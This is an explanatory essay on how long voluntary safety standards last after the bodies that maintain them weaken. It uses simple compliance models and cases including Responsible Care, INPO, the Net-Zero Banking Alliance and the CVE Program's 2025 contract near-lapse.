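# How durable voluntary safety standards are when the institutions that maintain them weaken

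## What a voluntary safety standard is and what its steward does

A voluntary safety standard is a written rule or procedure meant to prevent harm, which no law requires anyone to follow when it is published. Such standards cover garage doors, candles, toys, building materials and chemical plants, among other things. American engineering societies have written them for more than a century, and by the early 1920s Underwriters Laboratory (UL) was putting its label on over 500 million products a year, according to McAllister's *Harnessing Private Regulation* (2014). Each standard has a steward, an organisation that maintains it by revising the text, interpreting it, checking compliance or bringing its users together. Without a law behind it, a voluntary standard depends a good deal on its steward, and some stewards run short of money, lose interest, or come under the influence of the firms they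 oversee.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is the federal regulator for household goods. Its consumer guide, *You Can Help*, describes a safety standard as a set of requirements that a product usually meets by passing a performance test. An office chair, for example, has to hold a given weight, but the maker can decide how to achieve that. Other standards govern buildings, management procedures or staff qualifications. *Voluntary Standards*, CPSC's page of advice to manufacturers, says that the agency's staff regard product standards as a "safety floor" and urge designers to go beyond them.

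Standards and regulations can have identical wording, but only regulations are legally mandatory. The World Trade Organization's treaty on technical barriers to trade reserves the word "standard" for documents "with which compliance is not mandatory" and uses "technical regulation" for the mandatory kind. The treaty is excerpted in the *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates private standard-setting in the United States. Since 1981, Congress has required the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to rely on a voluntary standard instead of issuing its own rule when the standard would adequately reduce the risk and industry will probably comply. A voluntary standard therefore often takes the place of a regulation, and if its steward fails, there may be no mandatory rule covering the same risk.

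A law or regulation can also make a privately written standard binding by citing it. This is called incorporation by reference. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference Handbook* (2023) explains that it spares agencies from republishing material that already exists elsewhere. According to guidance from the Federal Register, the US government's official journal of rules, the cited text then has the force of law, though the public generally still has to pay for a copy.

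A standard is specific enough for an outsider to judge whether a firm followed it, unlike a general promise such as "We put safety first." Whether a document is a standard depends on its content, not on who issued it, so a company can write one for itself, and many do. According to McAllister, every Fortune 500 company has a code of conduct for its suppliers.

The shape of an electric plug is also a standard, but this kind needs much less maintenance, because a manufacturer who departs from the usual shape makes appliances nobody can plug in. McAllister observes that firms have strong commercial reasons to follow compatibility standards, and much weaker reasons to follow standards that make them bear costs that would otherwise fall on others. Only about 900 of the 8,500 ANSI standards in 1990 concerned health and safety, so the durability of technical standards in general is poor evidence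 about the durability of the safety standards among them.

### The steward's jobs

Writing and revising the standard is the steward's most visible job, though the steward usually does little of the drafting. It hosts the meetings and runs the votes, while volunteers write the text. Most of them are engineers and supply-chain managers, but consumer advocates, testing laboratories, and sometimes people who have been injured or have lost a relative also contribute. Most groups meet two to four times a year, according to CPSC. ASTM International, one of the largest American standards bodies, requires a review and ballot on each standard at least every five years. If revision stops, firms can keep following the old text, but it won't address hazards that appeared after its last edition.

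Someone also has to explain what the standard means. The US Food and Drug Administration examined a sample of medical-device applications from 2014 and 2015 and found that some manufacturers had cited the wrong version of a standard, or had claimed to use its test method when they had departed from it. The agency responded with written guidance. Without a steward or regulator, each firm interprets the standard for itself, and interpretations that are cheaper to follow would probably spread.

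A firm can be checked by its own staff, its customers or an outsider. Certification is a statement by a checker that a product, site or firm meets a standard, often shown by a seal. Under the international rules that McAllister summarises, a certifier must be independent of the firm and must keep checking after the first pass, for instance by testing samples from shops. The steward may do this work itself or approve others to do it. Certifiers are often less independent in practice than on paper, because the company being audited commonly chooses and pays the auditor. An observer who followed a major auditing firm through garment factories in Asia reported short visits and too few interviews. When checking stops, firms may keep complying for a while, but nobody can tell, and a careful firm can no longer prove that it differs from a careless one.

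A sanction is a loss imposed on a participant found to have broken the standard, such as expulsion, publicity or a fine. Many voluntary codes have no sanctions. The Forest Stewardship Council, a nonprofit that sets rules for timber production, is one of the stricter stewards. Certifiers working under its rules have withdrawn certificates from forestry operations, and campaign groups then publicise the withdrawal to buyers. Without sanctions, checks can continue, but firms lose nothing by failing them.

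A steward also convenes the standard's users. When young children were biting into liquid laundry packets, which are small dissolving pouches of detergent, ASTM brought manufacturers, doctors, consumer groups and regulators into one committee. The committee published a standard in 2015 and still meets to compare injury reports with the text. If a committee like that disbands, nobody combines what each company knows about its own accidents.

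The steward's other jobs all depend on the money it raises, but they don't necessarily stop at the same time when fundraising fails. Keeping a document on a website costs very little, while laboratories and inspectors cost a lot, so the standard's text would probably stay available after testing and inspection had stopped.

### Who the stewards are and how they earn their money

Most specialist standards bodies fund their work at least partly by selling documents, as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, notes in *Standards Organizations that Offer Free Access to Their Standards*. The International Code Council, which writes model building codes, is one of them, according to its *Standards developers, public access and copyrights in the 21st century*. The alternative is to let people read the standards for free and charge those who help write them. ASTM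 International rejected this model, arguing that high membership and project fees would keep people out of the committees.

A standards body can run on thin margins, as the accounts of ISO, the International Organization for Standardization in Geneva, show. ISO's review of 2024, *Shaping the future through standards*, gives a total income of 49.9 million Swiss francs. National standards bodies paid 22.6 million of that in membership fees and another 14.9 million in royalties on the ISO standards they sold. ISO earned 7.0 million from its own net sales and received 5.3 million in funding for particular programmes. Selling documents, directly or through members, thus accounted for about 44 per cent of income. The operating surplus for the year was 40,000 francs, though ISO held unrestricted funds equal to roughly half a year's operating costs.

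Some standards bodies also earn certification fees. BSI, the British national standards body, published 2,813 standards in 2025 and had 20,517 clients certified to the quality management standard ISO 9001 alone, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025*. Group revenue was £748.9 million. Certification gives a steward income for as long as firms want to be certified, and a reason to avoid losing clients.

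Trade associations are the most numerous American stewards. McAllister cites a count of about 300 that set standards, compared with 130 professional societies, 40 general membership organisations and 150 consortia. Trade associations are funded mainly by dues from the companies that the standard restrains. Nonprofits outside industry tend to combine grants and donations with certification fees, and a foundation can end a grant because its priorities have changed, even if the steward has done nothing wrong. Government offices sometimes maintain voluntary standards on public budgets that a legislature can cut. A single company can also maintain its own standard and fund it from its general budget, as the developers of the most capable AI models do with their safety frameworks. The same management then writes the standard, follows it and judges the result.

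### Weakening and durability

A steward can weaken by running out of money to do its work. It can also lose the attention of the people it relies on (staff, volunteers, member companies, the press), even if it is well funded. Or it can lose its independence, when the firms that follow the standard, or a funder or government with its own interests, gain control over its decisions. Loss of independence is the hardest of the three to see from outside, because the steward may still be well funded and active.

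Durability is how far a standard lasts after its steward weakens. It must be assessed separately for the text, compliance with the text, and the protection the standard was written to give. The text lasts if people can still find it and the steward has not withdrawn or diluted it. Compliance lasts if firms still follow the text. Protection lasts if people still suffer less harm than they would without the standard.

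Suppose a trade association publishes a standard requiring portable heaters to switch themselves off within ten seconds of tipping over. Every winter the association buys heaters from shops and tests them. Then several large members leave and the association closes its laboratory. The standard stays on sale at $60, unchanged, and manufacturers still print its number on the box. Five years later, only a third of new heaters have a working switch, and most heaters run on battery packs, which can catch fire even when the heater is upright. The standard now provides almost no protection, partly because most new heaters don't meet it and partly because the switch wouldn't prevent battery fires even if every heater had one.

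### Measuring the effect on injuries

The fullest guidance on how to tell whether a standard prevents harm is ANSI and UL Standards & Engagement's *Principles for Measuring the Impact of Voluntary Consensus Standards on Human Health* (2023). UL Standards & Engagement publishes the UL safety standards, so both organisations have an interest in a favourable answer, and one of the reasons they give for measuring is that good figures attract volunteers. Their central formula is short:

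Impact = effectiveness × conformance

Impact is the actual change in deaths, illness, injury or property loss. Effectiveness is how well the requirements, as written, deal with the hazard. Conformance combines how widely firms use the standard with how exactly they follow it. Impact is effectiveness multiplied by conformance, so a standard has no impact if either is zero. In the heater example, if the switch prevents 80 per cent of tip-over fires and 90 per cent of heaters in use have one, the standard prevents 72 per cent of those fires. If conformance falls to 30 per cent, it prevents only 24 per cent, even though its text has not changed.

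Such numbers are rarely available in real cases. An assessor first needs a baseline from before the standard took effect, which may mean before its publication, since some firms conform early. The assessor must then wait for new products to replace old ones in people's homes. The comparison should use injury rates because raw counts can be misleading. If injuries from a product stay level while the number in use doubles, the risk per product has halved. Even a fall in the rate may have another cause, such as a change in who uses the product or how they use it.

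UL Standards & Engagement met most of these problems when it studied its own standard for garage-door openers, which is meant to stop doors from trapping people. The national injury figures came from hospital emergency departments and missed anyone treated elsewhere. Nobody knew how many openers were in use, and the study could not control for other causes. The assessors therefore used a logic model, a step-by-step account of how publishing the standard should lead to fewer injuries, and looked for evidence at each step. They concluded that the standard had reduced the risk of entrapment. That judgement is reasonable, but it comes from the standard's own steward and doesn't include an estimate of how much the risk fell.

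Candle fires in American homes fell by 58 per cent after the early 2000s, a period in which ASTM published its candle safety standards. Candle sales fell by 35 per cent over roughly the same years, so fires per candle sold fell by about a third. This is a real improvement, but much smaller than the fall in total fires, and the standards can't be credited with all of it because other things changed too. Most of the evidence on compliance came from industry associations' assurances about their own members.

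The laundry packets are the best documented of these cases, but even there the answer depends on the measure. By December 2016, industry reported that nearly all packets on sale met the standard. CPSC staff then found no fall in the estimated number of emergency visits, but significant falls in hospitalisations and in visits per packet sold. The rate among children under five stayed at about 170 emergency injuries per million children a year. Each packet had become safer, but there were more of them in homes. The rate per packet is the fair test of the text a steward maintains, though a parent would probably care more about the rate per child.

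Two further difficulties make it hard to measure what happens after a steward weakens. First, as ANSI and UL Standards & Engagement point out, protection can outlast a standard because conforming products stay in use after it is retired. A safe garage-door opener protects a family for as long as it is installed, so injury figures may stay low long after new openers have become less safe. Detergent packets are used up within a few weeks, so a decline in their safety would show much sooner. Second, the steward often gathers the evidence. ASTM's committee kept asking for data on packet injuries by sales, age and severity, and a steward short of money or attention is likely to drop that work early.

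## Why firms keep to a standard, and when they stop

Firms follow some safety standards because it pays them to. A chemical company that prevents explosions keeps its plant running, and it probably spends less on insurance. Other standards mostly benefit people outside the firm, and a firm may follow those only because it expects trouble if it doesn't. A simple condition covers both cases. A firm complies if

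c ≤ b + p × s

where c is the cost of complying, b is the firm's own benefit from complying, p is the chance that somebody finds a lapse, and s is the firm's loss if they do. The product p × s is the average loss a firm should expect from breaking the standard.

Suppose complying with a standard costs a firm 10 and brings it a benefit of 3. The steward has a 0.5 chance of finding a lapse, which would cost the firm 20. The benefit plus the expected penalty is 3 + 0.5 × 20 = 13, which is more than 10, so the firm complies. Then the steward lays off half its inspectors, and the chance of finding a lapse falls to 0.25. The total is now 8, so the firm stops complying, although the standard's text, the cost of complying and the penalty haven't changed. A firm with a benefit of 12 would comply in either case, because the benefit alone exceeds the cost.

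| Firm's own benefit (b) | Chance of being found out (p) | b + p × s, with s = 20 | Complies at a cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 13 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.25 | 8 | No |
| 12 | 0.5 | 22 | Yes |
| 12 | 0.25 | 17 | Yes |

The firm with a benefit of 12 would comply even if nobody ever checked. The firm with a benefit of 3 stops complying once p drops below 0.35, because the expected penalty then no longer covers the 7 units of cost that its benefit doesn't. So the steward could lose almost a third of its ability to find lapses before this firm changed its behaviour, but one more small cut would end the firm's compliance. Compliance across a whole industry would probably decline more gradually, since firms differ in their costs and benefits.

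A weakening steward can also affect the other terms. A firm loses less by being expelled when customers have stopped caring who belongs, so s falls. If the steward's seal loses its reputation, b falls too. Firms act on their own estimate of p, which may be out of date. A firm may keep complying for years after the inspectors have gone because it hasn't noticed, or it may stop early because it has seen a competitor get away with a violation.

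The condition simplifies by assuming that firms decide only by calculation. Managers also comply out of habit or because they think it is right. One could count those motives as part of b, but then b can change with how the firm is treated, which matters below.

### Why compatibility standards last longer

In *International "Standards" and International Governance* (2000), Abbott and Snidal distinguish two kinds of problem that standards address. In a coordination problem, each party gains by doing what the others do. Abbott and Snidal associate this with network effects, where a product is worth more when more people use compatible products. In a Prisoners' Dilemma, everyone would be better off if all complied, but each party does better by not complying, whatever the others do. Abbott and Snidal associate this with ordinary spillovers such as pollution.

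The maker of an electric plug owes most of its sales revenue to following the standard, so it complies even if the expected penalty for not complying is zero. For a firm deciding whether to install a filter on a chimney, the cost is large and the benefit is small, because most of the cleaner air goes to other people. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, James Fearon recounts the same observation by scholars of international relations, who hold that states cooperate more easily on telecommunications standards than on problems resembling the Prisoners' Dilemma.

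If the steward of a compatibility standard closes, firms will therefore probably keep complying, at least until the technology changes. Compliance with a costly safety standard depends on whether anyone other than the steward supplies p and s. A shop that refuses to stock uncertified heaters, for instance, gives manufacturers a commercial reason to comply, but only as long as somebody still certifies heaters.

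### How exits spread

A firm's benefit from following a standard often depends on how many other firms take part, partly because firms in an industry can share a reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that in industry polls from around 1990, most Americans did not distinguish between one chemical company and another, except those living within a few miles of a plant. One company's accident could therefore damage the reputation of all of them, and good conduct did little for a company's own reputation unless others behaved well too. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each firm to leave the effort to others.

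When the benefit of belonging to a scheme depends on how many firms belong, one departure can cause more. Suppose a scheme has ten members, whose costs of complying are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and each member's benefit equals the number of members. Each firm's benefit is then 10, so even the firm with a cost of 10 is willing to stay.

Now the firm with a cost of 1 leaves. Nine members remain and the benefit falls to 9, so the firm with a cost of 10 leaves too. The benefit is then 8, so the firm with a cost of 9 leaves. This continues until only the firm with a cost of 2 remains, with a benefit of 1, and it leaves as well. If the firm with a cost of 10 had left first, the benefit would have fallen to 9, matching the highest remaining cost, and everyone else would have stayed.

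When a firm leaves this scheme, every firm with higher costs follows and every firm with lower costs stays. Which firms leave first matters more than how many do. The result also depends on how far each member's benefit exceeds its costs. If each member's benefit were one unit higher, the scheme would survive losing its lowest-cost member but would still collapse after losing the two with the lowest costs.

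The firm with a cost of 1 gains most from membership, so it is the least likely to leave because of the standard itself. It would need some outside reason, such as a lawsuit, a new owner or a political campaign. A steward that watches only its most reluctant members could miss this. (Some AI companies' pledges to pause development depend on their rivals in a comparable way.)

#### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

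The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a climate body launched in 2021 under a United Nations programme, resembles the example in some respects. Its members pledged to align their lending and investment with net-zero emissions by 2050. At its peak it had nearly 150 banks holding more than 40 per cent of global banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025).

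Banks began leaving the UN-backed climate alliance in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election (AFP, *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations*, 2025). Some American lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The departures started in the United States and spread to Canada and beyond (ESG Dive, 2025). In April 2025 the alliance gave its remaining members more flexibility. In August it paused its work and asked them to vote on whether it should stop being a membership organisation and provide guidance instead. It closed on 3 October.

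The sequence fits the exit example, but it doesn't prove that one bank's departure caused the next. Banks outside the United States often do business there, so many of them may have been reacting separately to the same political and legal threat, which would produce much the same pattern of exits. The failure of the April concession is also evidence about why banks were leaving. An easier standard lowers c, which helps if members find the standard too expensive but does much less for a bank that fears being sued for belonging.

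The alliance's guidance on setting climate targets remains public after its closure, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). Compliance is harder to judge. In early 2025, Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* (2025) found that Wells Fargo had abandoned both its 2050 goal and its interim 2030 goals, while the other five major American banks had kept their internal commitments. Singapore's three members also continued with their plans after the closure, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap left by closure* (2025). But keeping a target does not mean meeting it, and the Sierra Club, a campaign group, considered the American banks' targets too weak to meet global climate goals.

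The sister organisation for asset managers survived but weakened its standard. It suspended its activities in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left. In October it dropped the requirement that members commit to net zero by 2050, as Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025) reports.

The speed of the departures probably carries over to safety standards. A steward with large, wealthy members lost them within months, and a shortage of its own money does not seem to have started this. The legal threat could carry over too, because trade associations that write safety standards also bring competitors together. The survival of the banks' targets is less encouraging than it looks, because a promise about 2050 costs little to keep in 2025, whereas a firm pays every year to keep a guard on a machine or a filter on a chimney.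 Climate finance was also an election issue, unlike the safety of detergent packets.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry provides better evidence about what happens when p × s is close to zero. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The industry's main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (later the American Chemistry Council), responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care.

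Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices in areas such as emergency response, process safety and pollution prevention. The codes specified what a firm should do without setting targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could therefore, in principle, satisfy it by using less office paper.

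Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, though a board member called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." By the time of King and Lenox's study, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

There were reasons to think it might work anyway. Chief executives don't like looking bad in front of their peers, and the association held meetings where it could embarrass laggards. New norms might take hold, and firms could learn from each other how to cut waste. The opposing worry was that if clean and dirty firms could display the same commitment, outsiders would find it harder to tell them apart. A dirty firm could also cite its membership after an accident as evidence that it had been careful.

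#### Emissions

King and Lenox tested these expectations with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal record of factories' emissions. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit in each year and each branch of the industry, and measured how far above or below that level each plant was.

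Firms that joined were dirtier than comparable firms from the beginning, and between 1990 and 1996 they also improved more slowly. The gap in yearly improvement was statistically significant but small, at 0.045 on the study's scale of relative emissions, or about a ninth of the standard deviation of yearly changes. When King and Lenox looked only at changes within each firm over time, the gap was no longer significant. They were fairly confident that the programme had not sped up improvement, but less sure that it had slowed it down.

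The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by less than 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that activists and other outsiders may have turned their attention to non-members.

King and Lenox found no sign that clean firms were leaving to avoid association with dirty ones, so the unravelling in the ten-firm example didn't happen. That makes sense if membership required little, because a firm then has hardly any reason to leave a scheme that improves its public image. Responsible Care kept its text and its members throughout this period, and grew from 130 member firms to 160, but King and Lenox found no evidence that it gave extra protection to people living near members' plants.

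In an early draft of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger raised two objections to this study. The first was that firms chose whether to join, which could bias a simple comparison in either direction. The programme would look worse than it was if firms with the hardest pollution problems joined to get help, and better if firms that already planned to clean up joined for the publicity. Looking at changes within firms avoids some of this bias, but few firms joined or left during the period, so the estimate is imprecise. The second objection was that some of the figures on plants' output were poor. A plant whose production had fallen by 20 per cent might report its output ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80.

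They looked for an instrument, meaning a factor that pushed a firm to join without directly changing emissions at the plant under study. If local pressure makes Dow Chemical clean up a plant in New Jersey, for instance, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the company as a whole. When Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey shouldn't by itself change what the Louisiana plant emits, so if its emissions change, the programme is a plausible cause.

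The published version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so this increase would cancel about four years of progress. The earlier draft, which used a somewhat smaller sample, had found no average effect on pollution relative to plant size, and increases of 7 to 9 per cent in a few versions of the analysis. The size of the harm looks uncertain, but none of these average estimates shows that the programme reduced pollution.

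#### Accidents

The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Their main estimate is that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent.

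This result is weaker than it sounds. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, shows that before any adjustment, member plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 per 100 a year against 1.12. The large reduction comes from the model's estimate that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme. That is nearly four times the actual rate at non-member plants, which seems high even for an unusually dangerous group. The estimated reduction is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a loose threshold, and the apparent reduction in fatal accidents isn't significant at all. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, less than a quarter of the main figure.

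The instrument in this study was the share of a firm's emissions made up of hazardous air pollutants. Firms with a high share had to cut those emissions by law anyway, which made joining Responsible Care cheaper for them. The economists argue that the required cuts have little to do with accidents, since equipment for capturing fumes is separate from safety measures such as machine guards and pressure controls. This is plausible, but a firm that has to rebuild part of a plant to meet an air-pollution rule may well make it safer at the same time. If so, the program's estimated effect would include some of the rule's effect.

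Still, the programme quite plausibly did more for accidents than for emissions, and the slides give a reason that fits the compliance condition. Preventing accidents saves a firm money on liability and insurance, so b is high. Managers can often do it by being more attentive, and workers help willingly because they don't want to be hurt, so c is low. Cutting emissions may require new equipment, and several of the chemicals in the federal inventory were unregulated, so the firm gained little from cutting them. A signed annual report and some awkward meetings may be enough to get a chief executive to do something that already saves the firm money, but they are unlikely to get the company to buy a scrubber.

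#### Adding outside checks

In 2002 the association told a student newspaper that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and a security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 it required third-party certification across Responsible Care. King has since cited a federal report as evidence that his research with Lenox helped the programme improve (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

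However, certification does not seem to have made a measurable difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 member and non-member plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Accidents are rare, so a modest effect could easily go undetected.

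One possible explanation is that certification raised p but left s close to zero, so p × s hardly changed. Another is that the certifiers mostly checked whether a plant had a management system, which even a dirty plant can set up. Either way, a steward can't count on renewed inspections alone to restore protection.

#### What these comparisons cannot show

All of these studies compare firms that joined the programme with firms that didn't, and firms weren't assigned at random. Instrumental variables and matching reduce the resulting bias, but only under assumptions that the data can't fully confirm. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, as King and Lenox acknowledge. If so, some members only appeared to pollute more.

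Comparing members with non-members would also miss any benefit that Responsible Care brought to the whole industry, for example by teaching suppliers and customers safer methods. Better statistics on the same plants would not solve this problem. The faster improvement among non-members after 1990 is consistent with such a benefit, but also with tighter regulation or cheaper technology.

McAllister notes that observers have seen Responsible Care as an attempt to head off regulation after Bhopal. If it succeeded, the public lost whatever protection that regulation would have given at both members' and non-members' plants, so a comparison of the two groups would also miss that loss.

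None of these studies observed a steward getting weaker, which is their biggest gap on the question of durability. The Chemical Manufacturers Association was well established and its membership was growing, but Responsible Care had no working sanctions in its first years. Its record gives some idea of how firms behave once sanctions are gone, though firms used to strict enforcement might behave better for some time after it ends.

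### When someone other than the steward can punish

American nuclear utilities have their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees considered it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The title refers to the utilities' shared risk that a serious accident at any reactor could turn the public and the government against all of them.

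INPO puts pressure on a badly run plant through executives at other utilities, who have good reason to care how it is run. INPO's assessments also matter to the industry's insurer, so a poor one can cost a utility money. INPO can also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet." King and Lenox report that INPO had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown.

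A penalty of that size changes the arithmetic. Suppose that complying costs a plant 10, its own benefit is zero, and a shutdown would cost it 1,000. The plant will then comply even if the chance of being caught is only 1 in 100. A steward backed by such a regulator could lose most of its inspectors before compliance became unprofitable to maintain. The regulator can also send inspectors of its own, so p wouldn't fall to zero if the steward closed. (A legally binding agreement can do something similar, by letting courts impose the loss.)

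Responsible Care had much less regulatory backing than INPO, but the two cases differ in too many other ways to attribute INPO's record to the regulator alone. INPO oversaw fewer companies, and regulation reduced competition between them, so a utility that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to a cheaper rival. There is also no good comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that in concentrated industries nearly every firm tends to join a self-regulation programme at about the same time, which makes the programme's effect hard to isolate.

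Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, test more broadly how outside enforcement affects voluntary commitments. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to police themselves. Those facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, as the condition predicts, because surveillance raises p. The finding also suggests that a voluntary standard may lose some of its effect when a government cuts its inspectors, even if the organization that maintains the standard remains strong.

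Another of their findings fits the condition less well. Facilities were more likely to keep commitments made without an explicit threat of sanctions. Perhaps managers who volunteer are more willing to do the work than managers who sign up under pressure. If so, a threat can raise s and lower b at the same time. Or regulators may threaten the facilities they already distrust. Because the study is observational, it is hard to separate these explanations completely.

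Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement by deterrence. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to do what they had promised. A steward that can afford to inspect only a few sites would therefore do well to start with the ones that have poor records. But if the scheme is funded by members' dues or certification fees, the members who run those sites may also be the most inclined to leave when inspected.

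## When the steward's money runs out

Safety work often benefits people who haven't paid for it. Suppose 1,000 companies each save $50,000 a year by using a shared catalogue of product hazards, which costs $10 million a year to run. Together they save $50 million, five times the cost. If savings rise in proportion to spending, each extra dollar saves the companies $5 in total, but the company that contributed it gets back only half a cent. Each company therefore does better by letting others pay. Economists call such a catalogue a public good, and public goods tend to be underfunded.

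A steward can get round this by charging for access, as ASTM and ISO do when they sell documents. That works badly for a catalogue whose value depends on everybody using it. Such a steward tends to live on volunteers and small gifts, or on one large sponsor with enough at stake to pay for everyone. If the sponsor leaves, nobody else is used to paying. (CAISSI, the US government's AI testing and standards office, founded as the AI Safety Institute and later called CAISI, also relies on a public budget.)

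When money runs short, a steward will probably start with the cuts that save the most and cause the fewest complaints that year. Improvements and research can go first, because few people miss a database or an injury study that was never started. Skilled work that staff must repeat for every product or case, such as inspection, testing and analysis, goes next. New editions and new entries last longer, since users notice at once when they stop. The existing text goes last because keeping it online costs so little. Earmarked income can change this order. A steward that depends on certification fees will protect certification, even if revising the standard would prevent more injuries.

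This order is a prediction from costs and incentives, and cases from software security bear it out only in part.

### The CVE Program

Companies and researchers find tens of thousands of security flaws in software every year, and they need a common way to refer to each one. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program has provided one since 1999. For example, a Windows flaw that Microsoft fixed in 2024 has the identifier CVE-2024-43573. Each identifier comes with a public record describing the flaw and the products it affects. Governments, software companies and researchers all use the identifiers, and so do tools for finding which of a company's machines need an update.

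MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, runs the programme under a contract with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security. More than 530 software vendors, research groups and national agencies can also issue identifiers within their own areas, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026).

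CVE is more like the electric plug than the chimney filter, because a vendor gains by using the same number for a vulnerability as everyone else and doesn't need to be threatened with a sanction. The shared number protects users by making it quick to match a warning from one company to the right update from another. Matt Tait of the security firm Corellium told KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a cybersecurity news site, that without CVE, companies would have to watch many other sources. They might then set the wrong priorities and leave vulnerable software in use for longer.

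#### The near-lapse of April 2025

On 15 April 2025 Yosry Barsoum, a vice president of MITRE, warned the programme's board that the contract would expire the next day. He expected a break in service to harm national vulnerability databases, security tools, incident response and critical infrastructure. MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity that the website would stay up but that no new entries would appear after 16 April. The existing entries would have survived, as the predicted order suggests, but they would have lost much of their value within weeks because defenders most need to know about flaws they haven't patched yet.

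CISA extended the contract late that night, as Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports. It used an option in the existing contract that gave the programme 11 more months, until 16 March 2026, and the service continued without interruption.

The sums were small for a system on which so much depends. Federal spending records list $3,983,116 for the option, according to the blog Open Source Security (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* (2025) puts the whole contract at $57.8 million, while KrebsOnSecurity gives about $40 million. The two figures may count different things, such as the contract's ceiling and the money committed so far. The contract also paid for a related catalogue of common programming errors, so neither figure is the cost of CVE alone. The programme's annual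 operating budget is not public, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*.

MITRE is a large organisation, but Open Source Security argues that the law prevented it from covering the $4 million gap itself. MITRE runs CVE through a federally funded research centre, and such a centre can spend money only on work under a federal contract. The blogger admits to being no great expert on this, but the rule would explain why MITRE planned to stop on the day the contract ended. That month MITRE also announced about 442 layoffs, after the Trump administration had cancelled more than $28 million of its contracts.

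CISA has denied that money was the problem. Matt Hartman, then its acting head of cybersecurity, wrote that there was "no funding issue, but rather a contract administration issue." His successor, Nick Andersen, called it a "workflow issue," according to CPO Magazine. But Barsoum said the government had "identified incremental funding," which sounds more like a search for money. People close to the programme told KrebsOnSecurity that its funding had previously been settled only at the last minute.

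If CISA is right, we can learn little from the episode about how a steward behaves when it runs out of money. It still shows how vulnerable the programme was, because a paperwork delay would have stopped new entries just as soon as a cancelled budget would have.

#### Rival plans

By the end of 16 April, several groups had put forward alternatives or additions to CVE. Members of CVE's board announced the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit they had been working on for about a year, meant to give the programme a long-term home with many funders. Seven of the foundation's eight founders were sitting board members, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Two security specialists, one from Luxembourg's computer emergency centre and one from Google, introduced the Global CVE allocation system, in which participating organisations issue numbers without a central authority. The European Union's cybersecurity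 agency, ENISA, launched a vulnerability database.

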